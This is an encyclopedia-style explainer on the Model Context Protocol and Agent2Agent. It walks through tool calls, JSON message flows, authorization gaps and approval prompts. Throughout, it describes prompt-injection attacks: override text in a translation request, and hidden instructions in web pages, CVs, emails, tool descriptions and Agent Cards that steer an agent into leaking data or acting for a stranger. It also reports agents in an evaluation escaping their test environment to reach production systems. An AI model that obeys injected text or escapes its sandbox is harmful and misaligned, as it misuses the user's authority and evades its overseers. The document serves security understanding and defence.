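# The Model Context Protocol, Agent2Agent and concern about multi-agent AI risk

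## Language-model agents, tools and prompt injection

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one AI agent hand work to another. Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024 with the post *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Google released A2A on 9 April 2025, and *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) named more than 50 technology partners.

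Since the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent launched, security researchers have found weaknesses in how people use them. There is also a larger worry that agents which are safe alone may do harm when they interact. People disagree about how far the two launches caused this worry, and about whether interaction creates new dangers or only enlarges those that a single agent already poses. The single-agent dangers start with how a language model handles text.

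### Context windows and tool calls

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It repeats this prediction to produce longer text, such as a page or a computer program. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account for a single request. Developers who build an application on a model use the window for standing instructions, the user's message, the conversation so far and sometimes documents. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes a window of 16,000 tokens, four times that of the standard version of the same model, as holding about 20 pages of text. Later models have much larger windows, but they can still draw only on their training and what is in the window.

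On its own, such a model can only produce text. OpenAI pointed out in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that the text may contain useful instructions, but that some other process has to carry them out. A tool supplies that process. It is a function in ordinary software, such as one that searches for flights or sends an email, and the application runs it when the model produces the right request. Developers call this exchange a tool call, and it has four steps:

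1. The developer describes each available function to the model: its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. The description goes into the context window.
2. The user writes a request. If the request is for the weather in Boston, the model produces, in place of an answer, a short piece of structured text that names the function `get_current_weather` and fills in Boston as the location.
3. The application recognises this text as a call and runs the function.
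4. The application adds the result to the context window as more text, and the model continues from there with an answer or another call.

OpenAI trained two of its models for this in June 2023 and named the feature function calling. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, explained on the day of the release that the model returns a description of the function to call and the developer's own code executes it. The application, not the model, connects to the mail server or the airline's database, usually with the user's login. Two of the four steps also put text that the user did not write into the context window, namely the tool's description and the tool's result.

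OpenAI launched ChatGPT plug-ins, a forerunner of function calling, in March 2023 with services from Expedia, KAYAK and ten other companies. Users chose which plug-ins to switch on at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT then placed the documentation for each in the model's context. A plug-in's maker supplied a file with one description for users and another for the model, so the text that steered the model could differ from what was written for users.

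### What makes a system an agent

For years the word "agent" had no widely agreed meaning. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Agreement was still incomplete. A few weeks later, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's press material still defined an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user", which would also describe a good deal of ordinary software. The narrower sense is more useful here, so "agent" means a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can act through software tools.

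The loop separates an agent from a program that merely contains a model. In an agent, the result of each tool call goes back into the context window and influences which call the model produces next, so the sequence of calls is not fixed in advance. Software that always fetches an order, drafts a reply and files a copy follows a fixed path, even if a model writes the reply.

Suppose a travel assistant has access to its user's email and calendar and can exchange messages with an airline's agent. The user asks it to get her to a conference in Barcelona. The assistant searches her email for the invitation, finds the dates and checks her calendar for clashes. It then sends a request to the airline's agent, which returns two fares and a question about luggage. The assistant asks her the question, books the cheaper fare, blocks out the week in her calendar and emails her colleagues that she will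 be away.

Travel is a common example in the documentation of both protocols. Model Context Protocol's *Server concepts* describes planning a Barcelona holiday with tools that search for flights, create a calendar entry and send an out-of-office email. A2A Project's *What is A2A?* divides an international trip among separate agents for flights, hotels, tours and currency. An assistant that reads the user's inbox and deals with an airline's agent combines the two arrangements. It has an obvious weakness, because anyone who knows the user's email address can put text into its context window.

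### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison (2022) coined the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside published examples of the problem. Goodside had prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to ignore the translation task and write something else, and GPT-3 followed the order. It did the same after he added a warning to his prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model should carry on translating.

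Willison traced the problem to the way developers build prompts. They join strings of text, so the model receives the developer's instruction and the stranger's sentence as one continuous text. He compared this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable website takes whatever a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a command in SQL, the language of database queries. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command with a placeholder and sending the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine never treats that text as a command.

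Willison hoped for a similar arrangement with models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that OpenAI already had a model with separate inputs, and that injections placed in the data input still worked. Within days, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably prevent prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought that separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the design of language models at the time.

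In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took up the same comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that SQL injection can be fixed because a database processes commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model has no such separation and predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the right place, mark outside material with tags, or run a detector over incoming text. He grants that these measures can make attacks harder, but they impose a distinction on a technology that lacks one, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. He argues from how the models work and gives no figure for how often a well-defended system would fail.

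Goodside typed the hostile text himself, but in indirect prompt injection the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that the system will later process. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) describes early demonstrations. In one, instructions in the middle of a full Wikipedia article made a search application built on GPT-4 look up a particular string, and the search result contained a second set of instructions. In another, the instructions were inside an image.

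A mistranslated sentence does little damage, but the risk grows when models can use tools. In April 2023, as developers rushed to add them, Willison wrote in *Prompt injection* that the problem had turned "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". OpenAI's testers had already found that plug-ins without safeguards could inject prompts and send fraudulent email. The same year, Willison reported what he called the first working attack of this kind he had seen on ChatGPT plug-ins. In that attack, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, a web page fetched through one plug-in led to a leak of private data. OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user before any step with real consequences, such as a purchase. The travel assistant can ask before it acts, though this makes it less convenient to use, but it can hardly limit itself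 to trusted sources, since an inbox consists largely of other people's text.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program in the assistant's position is called a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

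Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns code into something a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

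Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters", the user and the company, and had no way to keep their authority separate. Checking for that one file name would have protected only that file. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a kind of key that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. If a user had to give the compiler a key instead of a file name, she could only give it keys she held.

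The travel assistant may act on instructions from more than two parties. Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the user's passport scan, and the assistant obeys. The mail service accepts the valid login and sends the message, just as Tymshare's operating system allowed the write. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because it needs a program that can state whose authority it is using for each request. A model produces a tool call from everything in its context window, and nothing in the call identifies which text led to it. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He tells designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For this assistant, that means reading and sending mail, changing the calendar and buying tickets.

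### From custom connectors to shared standards

None of this slowed the demand for connections. David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, recalled in Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026) that the idea came from his irritation at copying code and documents into a chat window and copying the answers out again. Function calling could have spared him the copying, but somebody had to write the code behind each function and rewrite it for the next application. Plug-ins were a product for ChatGPT, though OpenAI had said at their launch that it expected open standards to emerge and was working on an early attempt at one.

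Soria Parra calls the difficulty an N times M problem. If 10 applications each need to reach 100 services, and every pair needs its own connector, developers must write 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service implements the standard once, which makes 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. Doubling both numbers raises the custom connectors to 4,000 but the shared implementations only to 220. Software developers had already used this approach in the Language Server Protocol, which standardizes the link between code editors and programming languages. NSHipster's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* treats that protocol as MCP's model.

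A shared standard cuts the number of connectors, but the 1,000 possible pairings remain, and a client and server can now be connected without any developer having examined both. Soria Parra describes the aim as a plug-and-play system in which any client can connect to any server. He says that OAuth, the usual standard for granting one service access to another, was a poor fit at first because it mostly assumes that the two sides know each other in advance. He acknowledges that MCP amplifies prompt injection, since it brings more outside text into a prompt that does not mark which sources deserve trust. He also argues that much of the problem comes from language models themselves and would exist without MCP, and the attacks of 2022 and 2023 support this.

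Connecting agents to one another creates the same problem, but the number of connections grows faster. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 agents from 20 companies could need 190 separate arrangements. A2A replaces those with one, but it connects an agent to another agent rather than to a tool. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes a tool as having structured inputs and outputs and usually answering in a single exchange, like a calculator or a database query. An agent plans, keeps track of a task over time, may ask questions back, and behaves less predictably. The assistant's calendar is a tool in this sense, so MCP is the natural way to reach it. The airline's agent has its own model, tools and instructions from the airline, none of which the assistant sees. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) gives the A2A specification's distinction that MCP covers how an agent uses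 a tool, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another.

In practice, the distinction between tools and agents is less clear. According to the A2A project's documentation, an agent might offer some of its simpler skills through MCP, where they would look much like tools to a caller. A tool may also use a language model to produce its answers. If the airline's flight-search tool answered queries with a model, the travel assistant would be dealing with another agent, but nothing in the protocol would indicate this.

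## How a Model Context Protocol connection works

An MCP connection involves a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the model, such as the travel assistant, Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data. The host opens a separate client for each server, and that client handles the connection. Suppose the travel assistant uses a travel company's server that searches for and books flights, a second server for the user's email and calendar, and a third that reads files on her laptop, where she keeps a scan of her passport. The host then runs three clients.

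In the Model Context Protocol architecture of November 2024, a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host keeps the conversation and controls whatever passes between servers, so the travel company's server gets nothing from the user's inbox unless the host sends it. The user has to trust the host more than any other program, because it enforces these boundaries and neither she nor the servers can easily check that it does.

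### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. In the usual arrangement, which Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024) calls stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess and the two exchange lines of text through the server's standard input and output. The first specification also allowed a server to run as an independent process that many clients could reach over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A travel company would offer a remote server to its customers this way. Remote servers were not yet available at launch, and Willison noted that day that the only way to try MCP was to run servers on one's own computer with Anthropic's Claude Desktop app, after editing a configuration file by hand.

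The user has to trust whoever wrote the file server's code, because a subprocess can normally open any file that she can. The host can send the server a list of "roots", the folders it should work in, such as one for travel documents, but roots are only advisory. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* (2024) explains that servers run code the client cannot control, so the operating system has to keep a server out of other folders. The travel company's server runs on the company's machines and has no such access to the laptop, but the user has to trust the company with everything the assistant sends it.

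### One request from start to finish

The host connects to its servers before the user asks for a flight from New York to Barcelona on 15 June. Clients and servers communicate in JSON-RPC, a standard message format. Each request has an ID, a method name and any inputs, and the reply repeats the ID.

The connection opens with a handshake, which Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2024) sets out. The client sends its name, the protocol version it uses and the optional features it supports, and the server replies with the same details about itself. Nothing in the exchange proves either name. An impostor could call itself the travel company's server and complete the handshake, so the host has to trust that whoever configured the connection pointed it at the right program. (Since a revision of July 2026, clients send these details with every request instead.)

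Next, the client asks which tools the server offers. The messages here are simplified from the format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024):

```json
{ "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server replies with a list, which in this case has one entry:

```json
{
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "tools": [{
      "name": "searchFlights",
      "description": "Search for flights between two cities",
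      "inputSchema": {
        "origin": "string",
        "destination": "string",
        "date": "string"
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The host combines the lists from all three servers into one registry for the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes. Each server still has its own client and connection, but the tool descriptions from all three share one context window, and any of them can affect what the model does next. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, points out that in standard MCP the model receives these descriptions unverified. The host has to trust each server to describe its tools honestly, and an attacker can abuse that trust by hiding instructions in a description.

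From the user's request and the descriptions, the model produces a call to `searchFlights`. The host looks up which server offers that tool, asks the user for approval if its developers built in such a step, and has the right client send the call:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "searchFlights",
    "arguments": {
      "origin": "New York",
      "destination": "Barcelona",
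      "date": "2027-06-15"
    }
  }
}
```

The server has to take it on trust that the user wants this search, since nothing in the message shows which text led to the call. It searches and replies:

```json
{
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "08:10, one stop, $540. 18:45, direct, $690."
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the context window. If the search had failed, the server would have set `isError` to true and put the reason in the text, where the model could read it and try another date. The host also has to trust the result, because when a later call books the flight and the reply reports success, the host has no other evidence that a booking exists. The text field can also hold any text, including instructions.

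A server can change its tools after the host has connected. If it declared at the start that it announces such changes, it should notify the client, which then requests the tool list again. The message flow in the first specification has no step for the user to review the new descriptions. Hosts have not always followed that flow. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) surveyed four popular hosts and found that a host had to restart its clients to pick up changed names and descriptions. Either way, users have to trust that a tool hasn't changed since they approved it.

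### Resources and prompts

Servers can also offer resources, which are data for the model to read, and prompts, which are templates for requests. Model Context Protocol's *Server Features* (2024) distinguishes tools, resources and prompts by who controls their use.

| Feature | What the server supplies | Who decides when to use it | Example for the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A function | The model | Search for flights |
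| Resource | Data | The application | The user's calendar for June |
| Prompt | A template | The user | "Plan a vacation" |

Each resource has an address, such as `calendar://events/2027-06` for one month's events. A passport scan can also be a resource. The host application may pass a whole resource to the model, select parts of it or let the user pick, so users rely on its developers to choose sensibly.

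A prompt might appear as a menu item or a slash command. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, the user picks "Plan a vacation" and fills in the cities, the dates, a budget of $3,000 and her interests. The travel server returns messages built from these details, and the host adds them to the conversation. Later documentation clarifies that prompts are "user-controlled" in the sense that the user decides when to use them, while the server defines their content. The format in Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2024) also lets the server label a message as coming from the user. The user therefore has to trust the server's author to write, in effect, part of her request.

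The vacation template can also lead the model to call a weather tool on a different server. The documentation presents this as a strength of the protocol, and it is useful for planning a trip. It also lets one server's text affect how the model uses another server's tools, even when everything works as intended. The rule that isolates servers from one another protects their data but does little to limit this influence.

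### Sampling

Most requests in MCP go from client to server, but sampling lets a server request output from the client's model. A server's developer can then use a language model without paying for one or having an account with a model provider.

In the official example, a tool called `findBestFlight` gathers 47 flights from the airlines and has to weigh a cheap overnight flight against a convenient morning one. The server sends the client a `sampling/createMessage` request containing the list of flights, the user's preferences and a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) that describes the model as a travel expert. The server can suggest a model and rate how much cost, speed and intelligence matter, but the client makes the final choice. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) describes a flow in which the client shows the request to the user, who can edit or refuse it, and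 then passes it to the model. The client shows the user the output and returns the approved version to the server, which uses it to present three recommendations.

The two reviews are the main safeguard, but the first specification only recommended them. Without them, the user has to trust the server with her model, which runs at her expense or her provider's. The server relies on the client to return what the model produced. Sampling requests are separate from the main conversation, which limits what they can reveal, although the first specification let a server ask the client to include context from MCP servers.

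The flight request also labels the server's text as a message from the user. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes marking each sampling request with the server it came from, so clients can tell a server's prompts from the user's.

Sampling makes it even harder to distinguish a tool from an agent, because a server could run its own loop on the user's model by requesting one output after another. In July 2026 the project deprecated sampling and advised developers of new servers to connect directly to a model provider.

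### What the user sees and what the model reads

During the flight search, the user may see a short notice that the assistant is using a tool, followed by two fares. The model's context contains the names, descriptions and input formats of the tools on all three servers, and the full text of the result. ChatGPT plug-ins had separate descriptions for users and models, whereas MCP's first specification gave each tool a single description. The specification called this description human-readable but did not require hosts to display it.

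*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* covers four hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. A complete display lists every tool with its description and parameters, but some of the hosts used a simpler one. Some also hid the inputs and result of each call until the user opened them. By default, the hosts asked the user to confirm each call.

A larger survey a year later found that such confirmation was uncommon. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 of them development kits for building agents. Only 7 asked the user before an ordinary MCP call, and 32 had no approval step in their default setup. Those 32 were all 16 development kits and 16 of the 25 applications. Developers who build on a kit can add an approval step, so the share of finished products with one is probably higher than the total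 suggests. The sample favoured popular open-source projects and excluded closed products such as Claude Desktop, which may explain part of the contrast with the earlier survey.

Servers can do little to make up for a missing approval step. Since March 2025, servers have been able to label a tool as destructive, but the label made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts. A later feature called elicitation lets a server send the user a question, such as whether to confirm a booking. Only 6 of the 32 hosts without an approval step showed these questions by default.

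An application's developers decide, in a few lines of code, whether a tool call needs the user's approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) contrasts NextChat, which runs a tool as soon as the model calls it, with ChatMCP, which waits for the user. The study attributes this difference to the standard, which it says specifies no approval mechanism. The specification doesn't enforce approval, but it did recommend confirmation prompts from the start.

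Even asking the user to approve every call gives limited protection. When the assistant asks to run `searchFlights` with New York and Barcelona as inputs, the user can check the cities but not what the server's code will do with them. *ETDI* adds that she approves calls based on descriptions that may be misleading.

### What the first specification required

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) follows a common convention in internet standards, under which words such as MUST and SHOULD have their technical meaning only in capitals. MUST marks a requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reason. One of its security principles reads "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, so this was not a formal requirement. The page on tools confirms this, since it includes only the recommendation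 that there SHOULD always be a human able to refuse a call.

The specification's formal security requirements for tools all applied to servers, which had to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their output. It only recommended that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show her the inputs before sending them, check results before passing them to the model, set time limits and keep logs. A malicious server can ignore its requirements. The client and host are better placed to protect the user from such a server, but a developer could leave out all the recommended protections and still comply. The specification stated that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and left enforcement to developers.

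The specification required servers that used HTTP to check which website a request came from, because otherwise a malicious web page could reach a server running on the visitor's own computer. It also required developers to validate the inputs and outputs of prompts to prevent "injection attacks". That phrase may include prompt injection, which nobody knew how to prevent reliably.

The largest omission was authorization, which establishes what a client may do and on whose behalf. Model Context Protocol (2024) stated that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and that clients and servers could negotiate their own methods. This was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise of "secure, two-way connections" in the launch announcement, and with the requirement that servers control access to their tools, since a server cannot decide whether to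 open a calendar without knowing who is asking.

The omission is easier to understand given that users at first downloaded MCP servers and ran them locally, as AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* recalls. The file server on the laptop runs under its owner's login, so the operating system already determines which files it may open. A remote calendar server has no such login, so it needs another way to establish whose calendar the assistant is requesting and whether the assistant may only read it or also delete entries. In November 2024, each developer had to devise a way to do that. The project added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2025). Such a framework lets the calendar server verify that the assistant has permission to change the user's calendar, but not that the user asked for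 a particular change.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol specification warned developers that tools could run arbitrary code, but its security principles included no warning about tool descriptions. A later version advises treating descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

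## How an Agent2Agent exchange works

The travel company's flight-search tool takes three inputs and returns a list, whereas the airline's agent takes a request in ordinary language, works out what to do and may reply with a question. In A2A, the agent that asks for work is the client agent (here the travel assistant), and the agent that does the work is the remote agent (here the airline's). An agent can play both roles, so the airline's agent becomes a client agent if it asks a hotel's agent for a room. "Client" has a wider meaning in A2A than in MCP.

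The project froze version 1.0 of A2A in March 2026, and Ghumare warns that almost every field-level detail in the 2025 guides is now wrong. The overall sequence has changed little since *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described it in the month A2A launched. The client agent finds the remote agent, authenticates, sends a request, follows its progress and receives a result.

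### The Agent Card

The travel assistant needs the airline agent's Agent Card to find that agent. The card is a file that states an agent's identity, abilities and address. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows three ways of getting one. The assistant can request a file called `agent-card.json` from a fixed place on the airline's web domain, search a catalogue of agents, or use a card its developers configured in advance. A2A has no standard catalogue, so an assistant that doesn't know which airline to ask depends on whoever runs the catalogue it searches.

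A simplified card for the airline might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Example Air Booking Agent",
  "description": "Finds, books and changes Example Air flights",
  "provider": { "organization": "Example Air" },
  "supportedInterfaces": [{
    "url": "(web address of the agent)",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
    "protocolVersion": "1.0"
  }],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true },
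  "securitySchemes": { "airlineLogin": "OAuth 2.0" },
  "skills": [{
    "id": "book-flight",
    "name": "Book a flight",
    "description": "Quotes fares and books seats",
    "examples": ["One seat from New York to Barcelona on 15 June"]
  }]
}
```

Ordinary software can read the address and login method, but the skills are harder to process because they consist of names, tags, descriptions and examples with no fixed meaning. Ghumare notes that matching a request to an agent therefore takes either a model or a routing table that developers write themselves. If a model does the matching, the card's text can influence it just as an MCP tool description can. Anyone can publish a false card. The airline can sign its card so that clients can detect changes, but signing is optional.

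### What authentication proves

The airline's card specifies OAuth 2.0, so the assistant obtains a token outside A2A, for instance when the user logs in to her airline account. It sends the token in the HTTP headers of every request. The A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* describes these headers as separate from the A2A messages. The airline's server must check the token each time, and the assistant should check the server's certificate when the encrypted connection opens. Unlike MCP's first specification, A2A had a place for authentication from the start, in the Agent Card.

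If both checks succeed, the request came from software with a valid token for this customer's account, and the assistant has reached a server with a valid certificate for the airline's domain. Neither check shows that the airline's agent is competent. The specification describes skills as things an agent is "likely to succeed at", but the airline writes its own agent's list of skills, and A2A doesn't require any test of them. An agent with valid credentials could also steer customers towards the fare that earns the airline most.

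Compromising an agent would not invalidate its credentials. The airline's agent would still have a valid certificate if hidden text on a web page took control of it. Similarly, if a stranger's email led the assistant to cancel the user's flight, the airline would receive a valid token and an ordinary cancellation request. The airline would be no better able to refuse than Tymshare's operating system was when the compiler overwrote the billing file.

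AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) makes the related point that knowing who an agent is reveals little about what a particular task authorizes it to do. It cites an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents with the legitimate goal of solving a benchmark escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of anything that would help. AGNTCY develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in stressing this gap, but the A2A specification supports its description. It requires an authorization check on every request but leaves the rules for that check to each agent's developers.

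Authentication also brings back some of the pairwise work that a shared standard is meant to remove. With OAuth as companies commonly use it, somebody has to register the assistant with the airline, exchange a secret and manage it afterwards. AGNTCY points out that this has to be done once per partner and per agent. If 20 agents from 20 companies all call one another, they need 20 × 19 = 380 registrations, even though they all use the same message format. A draft internet standard would remove the need to register in advance.

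### One task from start to finish

The assistant now sends a message asking for flights from New York to Barcelona on 15 June 2027. A message is one turn of communication between the two agents and consists of parts, each holding text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. In A2A, every message from the client has the role "user", even when the assistant's model wrote it, so the airline's agent cannot tell from the role whether the traveller typed it.

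The message also has no field for the skill the assistant wants. An MCP call names the tool, here `searchFlights`, but the skill name `book-flight` appears only on the airline's card. As AGNTCY explains, the remote agent has to infer the skill from the free text. An airline that wanted to let some clients search but not book could not enforce this by checking the request for a skill name. It would first need something, probably a model, to interpret the text.

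The airline's agent can reply in two ways, according to A2A Project's *Life of a Task*. For a simple question, such as whether the airline flies to Barcelona at all, it can send a single message and the exchange is over. For a booking it would normally open a task, which is a unit of work with its own ID, a current state and, usually, a history. The task starts as "submitted" and moves to "working". Suppose the agent finds two fares but needs to know about luggage. It pauses the task and returns something like this, again simplified:

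```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-71",
    "contextId": "barcelona-trip",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Will the traveller check a bag?" }]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The assistant asks the user, then sends her answer with the same task ID, and the work continues. By default, the assistant's request stays open until the task pauses or ends, which suits a few-second search better than a week-long refund. For longer work, the assistant can check the task's state at intervals or keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen. It can also give the airline a web address for notifications, but it then has to verify each one, because a stranger who learned the address could send a false notification.

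Before it charges $540 for the cheaper fare, the airline's agent can pause the task again in the "auth-required" state and explain what approval it needs. If the assistant is working for another agent, such as one that manages travel for the user's employer, it can pause its own task and pass the request up. The agent above can do the same, until the request reaches a person. The specification recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent along the chain could read a credential passed through it.

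A2A doesn't define what such an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. AGNTCY quotes a working draft under which the pause itself authorizes nothing. Under the draft, agents also must not assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the agent's developers, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension allows it. The user's approval of the $540 fare would therefore not extend by default to a bag she added afterwards. But the protocol has no standard way for her to approve "up to $600, for this trip only".

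When the agent has booked the seat, it marks the task "completed" and attaches the booking confirmation as an artifact, which is an output of the task such as a document, an image or a set of data. Remote agents should use artifacts for results and messages for communication about the work. A client that loses its connection can miss status messages, so the specification rules out relying on them for anything critical.

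A task can also end as "failed", "canceled" or, if the remote agent declines the work, "rejected". Once a task has ended, it accepts no further messages. If the user wants a later flight, the assistant has to start a new task, which it can link to the old one by reusing the context ID.

### What the agents keep from each other

The assistant has bought a ticket without learning how the airline's agent found it, as A2A's designers intended. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, in its early version 0.2.1, already aimed to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state. Version 1.0 calls this principle "opaque execution". Agents cooperate based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without having to share their memory, their plans or how their tools work.

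This protects both sides. The airline can keep its pricing rules, customer records and standing instructions to itself, and it can replace its model without its partners having to change anything. The user's inbox and calendar stay with her assistant. An intruder who took over the airline's agent would have no direct access to either and would have to persuade the assistant to share information from them.

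The protection depends on what the assistant sends. A2A does not limit the contents of a message, so a badly designed assistant could forward a whole email thread as background. The airline's agent may then keep the thread. The specification allows a remote agent to use the context ID to maintain the conversation history its model reads, so text from one task can still be in the model's context window during the next.

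Opacity also hides problems. The client agent gets a card, a task ID and a series of states, as Ghumare puts it, but not the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The state would be "working" whether the airline's agent was searching for fares, repeating a failed step or sending the traveller's passport details to a contractor's agent. The assistant can ask the airline's agent for an explanation, but the answer would come from the agent whose conduct is in doubt.

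Some of this is also true of MCP, since the user of a remote server cannot inspect its code. But with MCP, the model in the user's own application normally chooses each tool call, and the host can record the call and its result. With A2A, a second model chooses the steps based on a context window that the first agent's host does not have.

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Connects | An AI application to tools and data | One agent to another |
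| Other side describes itself in | Tool descriptions with input formats | An Agent Card with a list of skills |
| Request contains | A tool's name and its inputs | A message, often in ordinary language |
| Usual form of the work | One call and one reply | A task that can pause and may last for days |
| Who chooses the steps | The application's model | The remote agent |
| What the caller can see | Each call and its result | Task states, messages and artifacts |

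### How the two protocols combine

Many systems would use both protocols. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop whose inventory agent checks stock levels through MCP, while an order agent buys from suppliers' agents through A2A. Habler and colleagues give an example in which both companies' agents use MCP tools. An insurer's claim agent is handling a customer's claim and has to arrange a rental car:

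1. The claim agent looks up the customer's policy in the insurer's database through MCP.
2. It finds the rental-car agent, authenticates and sends it a task through A2A.
3. The rental-car agent uses its own MCP tools to check which vehicles are available and to process the rental agreement.
4. It returns the result through A2A, and the claim agent includes it in its answer to the customer.

The claim agent takes no part in the third step. Its host never receives the descriptions of the rental company's tools, so it cannot screen them, and any approval prompts it shows cover only the claim agent's calls. The rental company controls approval of the rental-car agent's calls, because A2A leaves authorization rules to each agent's developers. The rental-car agent can still pass text from the rental company's tools to the claim agent in a message or an artifact, and that text could include an instruction.

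Habler and colleagues warn that attacks may cross from one protocol to the other. A weakness in A2A authentication could give an intruder access to the tools behind an agent, and information leaked through a poorly protected MCP connection could help someone attack the agents that use A2A. They analysed the design and report no attack on a working claims system, so their example is better evidence of where the security boundaries are than of how often they fail.

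A chain can be longer. In the A2A Project's example of a car repair shop, a customer's assistant describes a rattling noise to a shop-manager agent. The manager assigns the job to a mechanic agent, which uses an MCP tool to read the car's error codes and then uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent for a part. The customer's assistant deals only with the manager, so it does not directly see the scanner's output or the order.

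If the wrong part arrives, someone has to work out which step failed. Ghumare notes that A2A tasks at least have IDs that developers can record and follow, but that when a request passes from A2A to an agent that calls MCP servers, each layer keeps its own trace. The shop would need to match its A2A records with the mechanic agent's tool calls. If both looked correct, it would have to ask the supplier for records that the protocol does not require the supplier to share.

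## How both protocols spread across vendors

When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, it named two companies, Block and Apollo, that had already built the protocol into their systems. It also named four makers of programming tools, Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph, that were working with MCP. Two years later, Google, Microsoft and Amazon supported both MCP and A2A, and a single foundation co-founded by OpenAI hosted the two protocols.

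### From two companies to one foundation

OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025. On 9 April, Google said it would support MCP too and launched A2A with more than 50 partners. Google could support a competitor's standard while promoting its own because MCP connects agents to tools, while A2A lets agents communicate with each other.

Google ran A2A for 75 days before handing it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts the Linux kernel and many other shared software projects. The foundation took over on 23 June 2025 with the support of more than 100 companies (Linux Foundation, 2025). *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the companies that formed the new project with Google.

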